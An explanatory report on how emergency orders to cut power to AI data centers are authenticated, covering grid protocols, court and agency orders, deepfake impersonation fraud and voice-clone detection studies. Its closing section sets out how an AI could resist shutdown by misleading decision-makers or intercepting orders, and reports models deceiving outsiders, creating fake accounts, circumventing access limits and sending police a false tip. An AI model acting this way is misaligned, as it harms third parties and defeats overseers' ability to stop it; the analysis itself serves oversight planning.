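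Staff repeat instructions back in both routine operations and emergencies. NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that only the enforcement differs. In an emergency, a single failure to repeat an instruction back can be a violation, while in routine operations NERC looks at whether the company finds and corrects such lapses. Staff therefore don't have to remember a special procedure in an emergency, and a caller who wants to skip the repetition to save time is asking them to break the rule.

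Local utilities add their own rules. *Communications*, part of the switching rules of SnoPUD, a public utility north of Seattle, makes radio the main channel for switching orders and the telephone a backup when the radio isn't working at the job site. The utility records both. It also uses NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction, under which a discussion of options is not a command. That distinction would have been useful in Strasbourg, where someone asked the utility there whether it could switch off a substation long before the decision to cut the supply.

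Three-part communication was a response to confusion rather than fraud. After the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the official investigation recommended tighter communication between control rooms. Repeating an order back shows that two people agree on what the order is, but not who gave it, since an impostor can confirm the repetition as easily as a real grid operator can.

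### Who is on the line

Several other NERC standards make it hard for a stranger to get access to a grid operator's controls. The people directing the grid in real time must be NERC-certified. Companies must confirm the identity of anyone who will have access to their more important control systems and check seven years of that person's criminal history. When an employee leaves, the company has 24 hours to remove their physical and remote access. Control rooms must have physical barriers and entry logs, and visitors need an escort.

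The person who answers a telephone call can't see any of this and needs some reason to believe the call came from that desk. Staff in control rooms that deal with each other every day get to know each other's voices, and many grid operators have dedicated lines to the companies they direct. Both ends can also see the state of the grid on their own screens, so if an order to shed load arrives while the frequency is falling, the utility has independent evidence that the order makes sense.

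An order to stop an AI would come without that evidence. The utility's screens would show a healthy grid and a large customer drawing its usual power, so the control room would have to rely much more on knowing who was calling.

A familiar voice is also becoming weaker evidence that an order is real, because software can imitate it. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that organizations in critical sectors should assume deepfakes (convincing synthetic voices or video) are in use and require more than one form of validation for important actions. It also recommends that agencies set up verified channels before a crisis. The advice is sensible, but control rooms aren't required to follow it.

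NERC's communication standard COM-001 indirectly helps recipients verify orders. It requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a backup means of talking to one another that doesn't depend on the same infrastructure as the usual one, and to test it every month. The backup is meant for telephone failures, but it can also be used for a call-back check, in which the recipient confirms an order through a separate channel that they already knew and chose. Distribution utilities need a working channel but don't have to designate a backup.

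Another standard, CIP-012, requires companies to protect operating data traveling between control centers from tampering and eavesdropping, but it expressly excludes spoken communication. COM-002-4 doesn't prescribe a way to authenticate a caller. Control rooms may still have their own methods, but a company with a good one has good reason to keep it secret, so an auditor has to ask in confidence.

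Doubting a caller also carries legal risk, because the fines for ignoring a genuine instruction can be severe. Suspicion isn't one of the permitted reasons for refusing an Operating Instruction. However, a stranger's call isn't an Operating Instruction, and calling back to check isn't a refusal. A utility would probably be safe if the check took a minute or two, but a long delay during a real shortage would be much harder to defend.

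COM-002-4 covers the grid operator's call to the utility, but not the utility's call to the data center. Any duty to repeat the order back or confirm the caller's identity on that second call would have to come from state rules or the contract between the utility and the data center, and those contracts are seldom public.

### Firefighters in the building

Fire crews usually come because the site's alarm or staff summoned them. They arrive in marked vehicles and everyone can see the fire, so their identity is easier to accept than a telephone caller's. The International Fire Code requires fire officials to carry identification when they inspect a building, but shift engineers aren't expected to check badges during a fire.

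Incident command determines who has authority at the scene. US state and local agencies must adopt the National Incident Management System to receive federal preparedness grants. Under that system, either one incident commander takes charge or several agencies run a unified command, and each responder answers to a single supervisor. When command passes to another officer, the outgoing commander should brief the new one, in person if possible, and the people working there should be told. A site engineer who gets contradictory instructions from two firefighters can therefore ask who is in command and go to that person.

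Physical presence at the scene is less help in confirming an order to the utility, whose control room may be many miles away. If someone calls from the scene and asks it to cut the supply, the utility can check with the fire service's dispatch center, which should know whether it sent a crew to that address. The International Fire Code allows officials to authorize the disconnection but doesn't specify how the utility should confirm the request, though local agreements may well do so.

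A fire officer has no extra powers from being in the building. A real fire captain who asked staff to shut down a data hall because of the AI running in it would pass any identity check but probably still lack the authority to require it.

### Court papers and government orders

A court order is easier to check than a telephone call because the court keeps a record. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, the order must state the date and hour of issue, describe the harm and explain why that side was not notified. The court must promptly file the order with the clerk. A recipient can look up the clerk's office independently and ask whether the order exists.

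The rules also make orders easier to understand. A restraining order or injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, and it can't do so just by referring to another document. If an order covered a data center's utility feed but not its generators, anyone who knew the site could at least see the omission.

The way an order arrives is weaker evidence of whether it is real. Under the federal rules, a US marshal or someone specially appointed serves most court process other than summonses and subpoenas. But a restraining order binds the people it covers once they have actual notice "by personal service or otherwise", so a company can't safely ignore an order just because it came by email. It needs to contact the court to check.

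Confirming a court order may be slow if the case is under seal, as Microsoft's Rustock suit was. The public docket might show nothing, so lawyers for the company that received the order would have to check with the court. The federal rules set no deadline for the clerk to answer.

Agents with a search warrant come in person, so staff can check both the agents and the document. The agents must leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for anything they take. The warrant limits them to the place and property it names, and they can carry it out only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge has allowed another time. A lawyer on call could review these points while the site's security staff confirm the agents' identities with their office.

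Government agencies have less uniform procedures. PJM had applied for the Energy Department's September 2026 order on backup generators and knew roughly what it would contain, so it had little reason to suspect a forgery. A utility that received an unrequested order to disconnect a data center would have no application to compare it with.

The Energy Department's 2018 procedures call for it to send orders in a grid security emergency by the most expedient means available. This is reasonable if an attack has damaged normal communications, but it also means recipients can't count on a familiar format.

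California's Emergency Services Act requires the governor's emergency orders to be written and filed with the Secretary of State. They take effect as soon as the governor issues them, so a genuine order may reach a site before it appears in the public file. Failing to find an order there in the first hour isn't good evidence that it's forged, and a recipient would do better to ask the governor's office.

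### Checks inside the site

Data center staff rely on access control, change approval and a superior they already know. Access control limits who can reach the electrical rooms. Change approval requires someone to review planned work before it starts, so an engineer who finds a stranger at a breaker can ask for the approved procedure. In emergencies, staff generally follow a shorter process and complete the full paperwork afterwards.

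The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies must use. It also applies to many commercial data centers, because cloud companies must meet a version of it to sell to the government. For systems above the lowest security level, the catalog requires operators to have an emergency shutoff that authorized staff can reach easily, and to protect that shutoff from unauthorized use.

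The catalog also describes dual authorization, where two people must approve an action, which would make it harder for one deceived employee to shut down a site. But the catalog advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. At a site with few people on duty overnight, the second approver may be asleep at home.

Escalation is probably the most important check on an unusual order. A shift engineer who gets a call from someone claiming to be a government official can hang up and call the facility manager on a number the site already has. The manager can then contact the official's agency or the company's lawyers. This confirms the caller's identity only if someone reaches the agency. A manager's opinion that the story is plausible adds some assurance, but less than confirmation from the agency would.

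In a colocation building, it can be hard to tell whether someone is entitled to order a shutdown. Landlords commonly keep a list of who may request work for each tenant. Someone on that list may be entitled to have the tenant's own racks turned off, but not to shut down a hall that other tenants share. The landlord therefore needs to record what each contact may order as well as who they are.

The table lists the public requirements for each link. The last column covers what companies and agencies don't generally publish, often for good security reasons, and a planner should treat those details as unknown.

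| Link | Safeguard in public rules | What it protects against | What the public record doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator to utility | Three-part communication, trained staff, controlled access to important control rooms | Misheard orders, intruders at the desk | How control rooms authenticate callers |
| Utility to data center | Depends on state rules and the contract | Depends on the contract | Named contacts and any call-back check |
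| Fire service to site or utility | Incident command, legal limits on disconnection | Conflicting orders, orders without legal grounds | Local arrangements for confirming a telephone request |
| Court to company or utility | A specific written order and a court record | Vague or invented orders | How quickly a court could confirm a sealed order at night |
| Agency or governor to company or utility | Varies by statute, sometimes a written finding or public filing | Orders outside the official's powers | Emergency contact lists and authentication methods |
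| Manager to site staff | For systems under federal security rules, access control, change approval and a protected shutoff | Intruders and unapproved work | Escalation lists, and who may approve a shutdown at night |

### What the GridEx exercises have tested

GridEx, North America's largest security exercise for the electricity industry, should provide the best public evidence of how these links might perform under attack. NERC's information-sharing center runs it every two years. In the main part, called distributed play, utilities and other organizations respond to a simulated attack from their own workplaces. Senior industry and government leaders work through a crisis in a separate tabletop discussion.

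More than 370 organizations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up from over 250 two years earlier (SecurityWeek, 2025). The scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats (RTO Insider, *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026). NERC released its lessons-learned report on March 2, 2026. The American Public Power Association's summary (2026) mentions recommendations from both parts of the exercise and improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027, but includes no findings about communications.

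After an earlier exercise, GridEx V in 2019, NERC publicly recommended closer coordination with communications companies to help restore power after an attack. This recommendation concerns whether messages can get through, but a control room that receives a call could still have trouble deciding whether to believe the caller.

The public summaries suggest that the industry takes the loss of communications seriously, but they don't show how well it would handle a forged order. Participants can adapt the scenario to their own organizations, so some may have practiced handling one. A planner could ask the local utility whether it took part and whether any of its staff had to decide if a caller was genuine.

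### What the shutdown bills leave out

The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives, doesn't specify how a company should authenticate an order or require the order to be in writing. The company must send a confirmation after shutting off the AI. This would probably expose a forgery, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no record of giving the order, but too late to prevent the shutdown.

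Homeland Security could fix this without a new law. The bill calls for annual rules on companies' shutdown capabilities and for voluntary standards on shutting AI systems down, and either could include a way to authenticate orders. The bill also exempts from public-records laws any nonpublic information that companies submit, so they could register their emergency contacts without making them public.

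In September 2026, the Senate blocked John Kennedy's request to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The article does not make clear how a company would recognize a genuine order under the bill.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that whoever issues a shutdown order must know who controls the relevant mechanism, how to contact them, and how to verify the intervention. The company receiving the call must in turn verify the official. A contact list that both sides agreed on in advance would help both the issuer and the company.

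California's discussion has also focused on what companies must prove to the state. Jason Goldman, one of the governor's outside experts, said the executive order deals with who verifies a lab's safety claims and whether a model can be reliably shut down. One proposal in the governor's September announcement would place independent third parties inside AI companies to check their safety work. These reviewers could also confirm a state shutdown order in person, although the announcement doesn't suggest this.

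## Forged orders and impersonation: what the public record shows

As of late 2026, no data center is publicly known to have lost power because someone obeyed a forged instruction. The nearest cases come from other fields, where impostors have persuaded companies to hand over customers' data or transfer millions of dollars.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the chain of command is secure, because companies seldom publicize such mistakes. Donovan (2021), writing on a mailing list for network operators, recalled a telephone technician who hit an uncovered emergency power-off button on the way out, mistaking it for a similar-looking button that opened the doors at another data center. Donovan didn't name the company, and the accident is known only because a former employee mentioned it.

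A successful forgery might also go unnoticed by outsiders, since a site with working backup power would keep serving its customers without interruption. US utilities must report large disturbances to the Energy Department. The reporting thresholds include an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW for 15 minutes and 50,000 customers without service for an hour, and one wrongly disconnected data center could fall below both.

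The lack of public cases probably has more to do with motive than with secrecy. Most impostors want money or data, and cutting power to a data center gets them neither, so few may ever have tried. A hostile government or a saboteur might want the computers off for other reasons.

Impersonation is common in the electricity business, but the impostor usually poses as the utility and threatens to disconnect a customer who doesn't pay. Manitoba Hydro's *Scammers are still out there* (2023) describes a call to Louise Nowak of Supper Central in which the caller threatened to cut off the business's power in 45 minutes. Nowak knew the bills were paid and the utility didn't call customers like this, and doubted anyone could legally disconnect a business so quickly. Nowak was on hold with the real utility while the impostor fetched a "manager".

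Nowak's reasoning was sound for a small business but could mislead a data center engineer. Under the Crusoe order in Texas, the site has 30 minutes to disconnect after a genuine ERCOT instruction, less time than the scammer offered.

### Forged requests from the police

The closest parallel to a forged shutdown order is a forged emergency data request. US law lets a technology company give police a customer's data without a court order if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The company's staff have to decide quickly whether to believe an outside authority, and they can't take the data back.

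In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers posing as police, Bloomberg reported the following year. Apple supplied data for 93 percent of the emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta for 77 percent in the first half of 2021. Most of these requests were presumably genuine, so refusing them all could have led to deaths.

A federal case in Brooklyn shows how convincing an impersonator's request can be. Prosecutors said in 2023 that one of two defendants had used a Bangladeshi police officer's email account to ask a social media company for information about a subscriber, claiming the subscriber had extorted children and threatened officials. The company gave him the subscriber's address and telephone number. Both defendants pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges that included identity theft.

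The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were increasingly advertising such forgeries. Some were selling access to real government email accounts, and one also offered stolen subpoenas. Some forgers claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact the authority that supposedly sent it.

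PayPal did refuse a forged international request, which included a case number and a legal code and concerned a supposed child-trafficking investigation. The FBI doesn't explain in its notice how PayPal recognized the forgery. It also doesn't report how many forgeries succeeded, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the notice.

These cases apply well to government orders emailed to a company. A message from a real government account passes any check of the sender's address, and a real subpoena is a good template for a forged one. A utility or site operator would have to ask the agency itself whether the order is real.

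They apply less well to what happens next. An order to shut down a data center affects hundreds or thousands of customers, while a data request affects one. An employee who grants a data request may never hear about it again, but the manager of an employee who receives a shutdown order will hear about it within minutes. Staff therefore have much more reason to question a shutdown order, whether or not it is genuine.

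### Fake executives and ministers on video

In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It concerned a confidential transaction, and the worker suspected a scam. The worker then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. After the call, the worker made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million). The worker discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

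The worker was right to be suspicious at first, but was then convinced by a video call that the impostors had arranged. Contacting head office first would probably have prevented the loss. The same applies to an engineer who doubts an order and then gets a video call from the person who supposedly gave it.

Scammers in Singapore impersonated government officials in a similar fraud. The victim received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to the cabinet, then an invitation to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) confirms that the officials in the meeting were deepfakes. According to *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026), they included the president and foreign dignitaries, and discussed funding connected with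 the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

The impostors also had the victim sign a confidentiality agreement and produced forged documents, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report. Secrecy was part of the Arup fraud too, and it discourages victims from asking anyone who might recognize the fraud. A demand for secrecy is therefore a good warning sign, but a weaker one for court orders, because genuine cases can also be under seal, as Microsoft's case against the Rustock spam network was.

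Two other impersonation attempts failed. In July 2024, someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, called a Ferrari executive and mentioned a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. That September, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin had met the real Kuleba and noticed nothing wrong with the face or voice, but he ended the call because the questions seemed out of character. The State Department confirmed that the call was fake.

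Staff at a grid operator and a utility could probably catch an impostor in these ways because they talk to each other every day. But a shift engineer has never spoken to the Secretary of Homeland Security and wouldn't know what was out of character for the Secretary.

Arup also lost the money because one employee could send it without involving anyone who would have known the request was fake. Cutting all the power to a large data center ordinarily takes several people, any of whom might ask why. The Arup case is more comparable to a site where one person can press an emergency power-off button, or where the GPUs have no backup power and a single utility operator can shut them down.

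### Synthetic voices of officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the targets' personal accounts, whose contact lists could help them approach others. In December, the FBI updated its warning with evidence of such activity going back to 2023. According to CyberScoop, impostors had posed as members of Congress and as officials from the White House, the Cabinet and state governments.

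In the best-known impersonation case, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress in mid-2025, according to a State Department cable that news organizations obtained. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed.

Impostors have since used the method to target or impersonate less prominent officials. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, several relatives and a bodyguard. They suspect the group of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). The same month, US police reported that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, 2026).

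The sheriff is the most relevant of these to a data center, because site staff are more likely to get a call from local law enforcement than from a cabinet secretary. But in all these cases the impostors wanted money, information or account access, and none is known to have told anyone to operate a switch. The cases show that someone can cheaply produce a plausible official voice, but not that an engineer would shut down a building because of it.

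### What impersonation costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 32,424 complaints about people impersonating the government, up from about 17,300 in 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports losses of about $797 million, up from $405 million the year before. The 2025 losses average roughly $25,000 per complaint.

Business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is far more expensive. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3 billion, an average of about $121,000 per complaint.

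Most of this fraud doesn't seem to need synthetic voices. In 2025, the FBI began separately counting complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Only about $30 million of that came from business email compromise, which was 1 percent of all business email compromise losses. The true share is probably higher, since victims can't report AI they didn't notice. But a control room that protected itself only against cloned voices would still be exposed to an ordinary forged email.

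### Can people hear the difference?

Listening tests give a rough idea of how reliably a familiar-sounding voice identifies the speaker. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners in two groups. The first group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, they answered "same" about 80 percent of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same" to everything.

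The second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, asked the same question in an online game and collected 35,532 judgments on real speech and on clips from 138 voice systems. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 real voices with clones made from about four minutes of speech each. Random guessing would be right half the time.

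| Test | Listeners | Synthetic clips identified correctly | Real clips identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, second group | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 30% of clones, 61% of generic AI voices | 72% |

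In Lavan and colleagues' tests, listeners judged voice clones to be human almost as often as they did real voices. Müller and Choong's listeners did better, partly because many of the 138 systems in their test use older methods. The listeners were right 61 percent of the time on commercial systems, which an impostor could easily buy access to.

The figures for real speech matter just as much, because people may ignore a genuine order that sounds fake. In a 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, listeners correctly identified 73 percent of real clips, 9 percentage points more than in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recorded speech in general.

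That may be right, but the two versions drew their real clips from different collections. The other voices in a test also affect the result. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged the same 40 real voices to be human 81 percent of the time when they heard them alongside generic AI voices, and 62 percent alongside clones. Good forgeries may make real voices harder to believe even if people's general attitude hasn't changed.

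Suppose a control room judged orders only by how the caller sounded, with the error rates from Müller and Choong's game, and one order in 100 was forged. Out of 1,000 orders, staff would catch about seven of the ten forgeries and obey the other three. They would also reject about 355 of the 990 genuine orders, so only 2 percent of the orders they rejected would be forgeries. Real control rooms would probably obey forged orders more often, because operators expect a caller to be genuine, whereas half the clips in the game were fake and the players knew to listen for fakes.

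Software does better but doesn't solve the problem. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 percent of the time. If it made errors equally often on real and synthetic speech, it would still flag about 54 of those 990 genuine orders. Detectors also tend to do worse on speech from voice systems they weren't trained on.

An Operating Instruction is short and formulaic, which helps the recipient understand it but may make a faked voice harder to detect. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, the median score was 57 percent for scripted clips and 77 percent for unscripted ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for length. They suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

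Knowing the speaker may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognized a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time. Lavan and colleagues, however, think the voices of people we know personally may be harder to fake. It remains unclear how well two operators who have spoken every day for years could detect clones of each other's voices.

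Gohsen and colleagues had 30 participants identify cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and the distraction didn't generally make them worse at it. That is mildly encouraging for a busy control room, but a memory task is much less stressful than a grid emergency. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) is closer to the real situation because its clips were the openings of scam calls. Its participants did worse than chance, but there were only 22 of them.

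All these tests used recordings. On a live call, the listener can ask questions and judge the caller by the answers, but the caller can also pressure the listener.

### Ukraine, December 2015

In the best-known attack on utility control rooms, on December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They used stolen credentials to operate the equipment remotely, and at one company operators watched the cursor move across their own screens. The attackers had fooled office staff with deceptive emails months earlier, but they didn't forge an order or otherwise try to persuade anyone to open a breaker.

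The operators knew at once that something was wrong. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies then had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

Checks on a caller's identity would not have stopped this attack, because it did not depend on deceiving anyone in the control rooms. The attack is evidence that an attacker can bypass the utility's staff altogether, but it is poor evidence about how staff respond to a forged order. For a data center, the effect would be the same as any other loss of grid power.

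The attackers also flooded a call center with telephone calls, so customers had trouble reporting the outage. The same tactic could interfere with a genuine shutdown order, because the recipient couldn't call back to verify it if the lines were jammed.

### Why people comply and why they check

A hospital experiment published in 1966 resembles the situation of an engineer with a doubtful order more closely than most fraud cases do. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules didn't allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug (a harmless placebo) before an observer stopped them.

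In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult their colleagues. This time, 16 of 18 didn't comply. Both samples were small and hospitals have changed much since, but the contrast suggests that people are most likely to obey rank when they are alone and don't know what a normal order looks like.

An order to shut down an AI would be unfamiliar to almost everyone who received it, and an engineer working at night might have few colleagues to ask. Urgency makes a forgery even harder to catch because it discourages the phone call that would expose it, as criminals who send forged data requests evidently know.

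Data center staff have stronger reasons to resist a forged order than the nurses did. Their job is to keep the power on, and they can see how much damage a shutdown would do. Staff at Daejeon hesitated to cut the power even with a fire in the building. A forged order would probably meet more doubt than the Arup fraud did, and a second person at the site would make the deception harder.

An impostor can't easily fake being there in person from a distance, and one who comes to the gate risks arrest. But a false report can send real responders. In 2017, a hoax caller in Los Angeles reported a killing and hostages at a house in Wichita, Kansas, and the police who went there shot and killed an innocent man. The caller was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Firefighters responding to a hoax at a data center could look for smoke before cutting the power, but someone responding to a report about an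 AI might see nothing to show whether it was true.

Local procedure protected Nowak because the impostor's call didn't match how the utility normally treats its customers. It would help less in an AI emergency, because most sites have no normal procedure for one to compare a call with. A genuine order might be urgent, come from a senior official whom nobody at the site had met, ask for something unprecedented and arrive under seal. Fraud training teaches people to distrust these same features, so well-trained staff could easily reject a genuine order.

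## Could a misbehaving AI corrupt the chain?

The impostors in the public record were people, and most of them wanted money or data. An AI system facing shutdown would mostly use deception to keep the power on, by blocking the shutdown order. That may take less skill than causing a false shutdown, because a forger has to persuade someone to do something drastic, while blocking an order may only require making one person hesitate. Fraud training already gives staff good reasons to hesitate.

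There is no public record of an AI interfering with an order to cut its power. The concern rests on an argument about what such a system could do, and on tests and incidents that did not involve electricity.

### Three ways to interfere

The argument starts with an AI that acts to avoid or delay being shut down. An AI could do this without feelings or a wish to survive, because a system that works around every obstacle to its task might treat a shutdown as another obstacle. "Motive" here means only a consistent tendency in the system's behavior.

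A misbehaving AI could mislead the people who decide whether there is an emergency. If they decided to act anyway, it could interfere with the order on its way to the breaker. Over months or years, it could also gain influence over the institutions involved, so that nobody gives the order. These three possibilities depend on different assumptions.

| Step | Capability | Access | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
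| Misleading the people who decide | Producing false records or persuasive messages that survive a check | Its own logs, or a way to contact staff and officials | Getting around anyone who might stop it |
| Interfering with the order | Breaking into communication or control systems, or imitating someone in the chain | The systems that carry the order | Preventing this particular shutdown, having learned that it is coming |
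| Gaining influence over institutions | Advice good enough that people come to depend on it | A lasting role in monitoring, advice or control-room work | A steady aim over months or years |

Misleading people requires the least of an AI, since an agent at work often has an email account and writes part of the record of what it has done. Interfering with an order requires access that most AI systems don't have, plus some way of finding out that the order exists. Influencing institutions requires no break-in, but it does require an aim that lasts through software updates and changes of supplier.

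An AI could use these methods to cause the four failures, from an unwilling developer to people who can't agree in time, that Colgan and colleagues think would make a power cut necessary. They argue that all four happening at once would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck. They add that the AI might compromise the computer systems that would carry a shutdown order.

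Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four failures has a 10 percent chance and that they are independent. All four then coincide in one emergency out of 10,000. If the AI is both able and inclined to cause all four in one emergency out of 100, the combined failure happens at least 100 times as often, and nearly all the risk comes from that one case.

The one-in-100 figure is the weak point, since nobody has measured it. Colgan and colleagues assume an adversarial system and ask what it could do, without estimating how likely such a system is. A system that can cause one of the failures also can't necessarily cause the rest. For example, an agent that can falsify its own logs may have no influence over a developer's board, although commercial reasons might still lead the board to refuse to act.

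### Two disclosures from October 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

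The other disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the company's own Claude models exploiting software flaws, getting around access limits and submitting forms on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

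Neither case involved power systems, and in neither does the AI appear to have been trying to avoid a shutdown.

In nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for the test, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

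Haiku's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". Anthropic attributes most of the other actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

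These explanations are believable, and they matter for judging what the models are like. But a control room that received an invented report of an emergency would have the same problem whether the sender meant to deceive anyone or was completing an exercise.

The Philadelphia tip did no damage because it ended up in the spam folder. It arrived on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The warning came 81 days after the tip. In an emergency with only hours to decide, a developer that slow couldn't tell people in time which reports its system had made up.

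The fake accounts could also mislead a manager who doubts an order. The manager may feel reassured if three people vouch for it, or more doubtful if three people object, but their views are useful evidence only if they really are three different people.

### What the replays found

To find out why the model had done it, AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 was working from and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

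They also asked the model directly about the maintainer. With enough of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, yet it attacked when it returned to the task. Six of the seven models they tested this way showed the same mismatch between their answers and their actions. So an official who questions an AI about its intentions may get an honest, sensible answer that doesn't predict what it will do next.

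The model's reasoning was also one-sided. It accepted weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file written for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use these assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found no equally weak arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from a bias toward finishing the task, though they had no details of the model's training and describe their evidence on the cause as indirect.

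To see whether the behavior was a fluke, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 32 percent. The other six did so in at most 8 percent of runs, and two never did.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much quicker to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better behavior and how much is recognizing the test. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct observation that the simulator was making up the results of its actions, so the model might behave differently on the real internet.

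The models also had different reasons for stopping short. Some mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and two others mostly ran into practical barriers, such as being unable to open an email account. This is encouraging for defenses that rely on barriers such as padlocks, but less so for those that rely on the model's restraint, because a more capable model will get past more of the barriers.

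All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises that instructed the model to break into something. It shows that current models sometimes deceive outsiders to finish a job, but not how often they would do so to stop someone from switching them off.

### Would anyone notice, and would the AI resist?

Escalation starts with monitoring, and AI companies increasingly use AI to do it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has an AI system read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to anything dangerous. The staff must then pause the agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In an electrical room, by contrast, the default is to leave the power on until someone is sure it should be cut.

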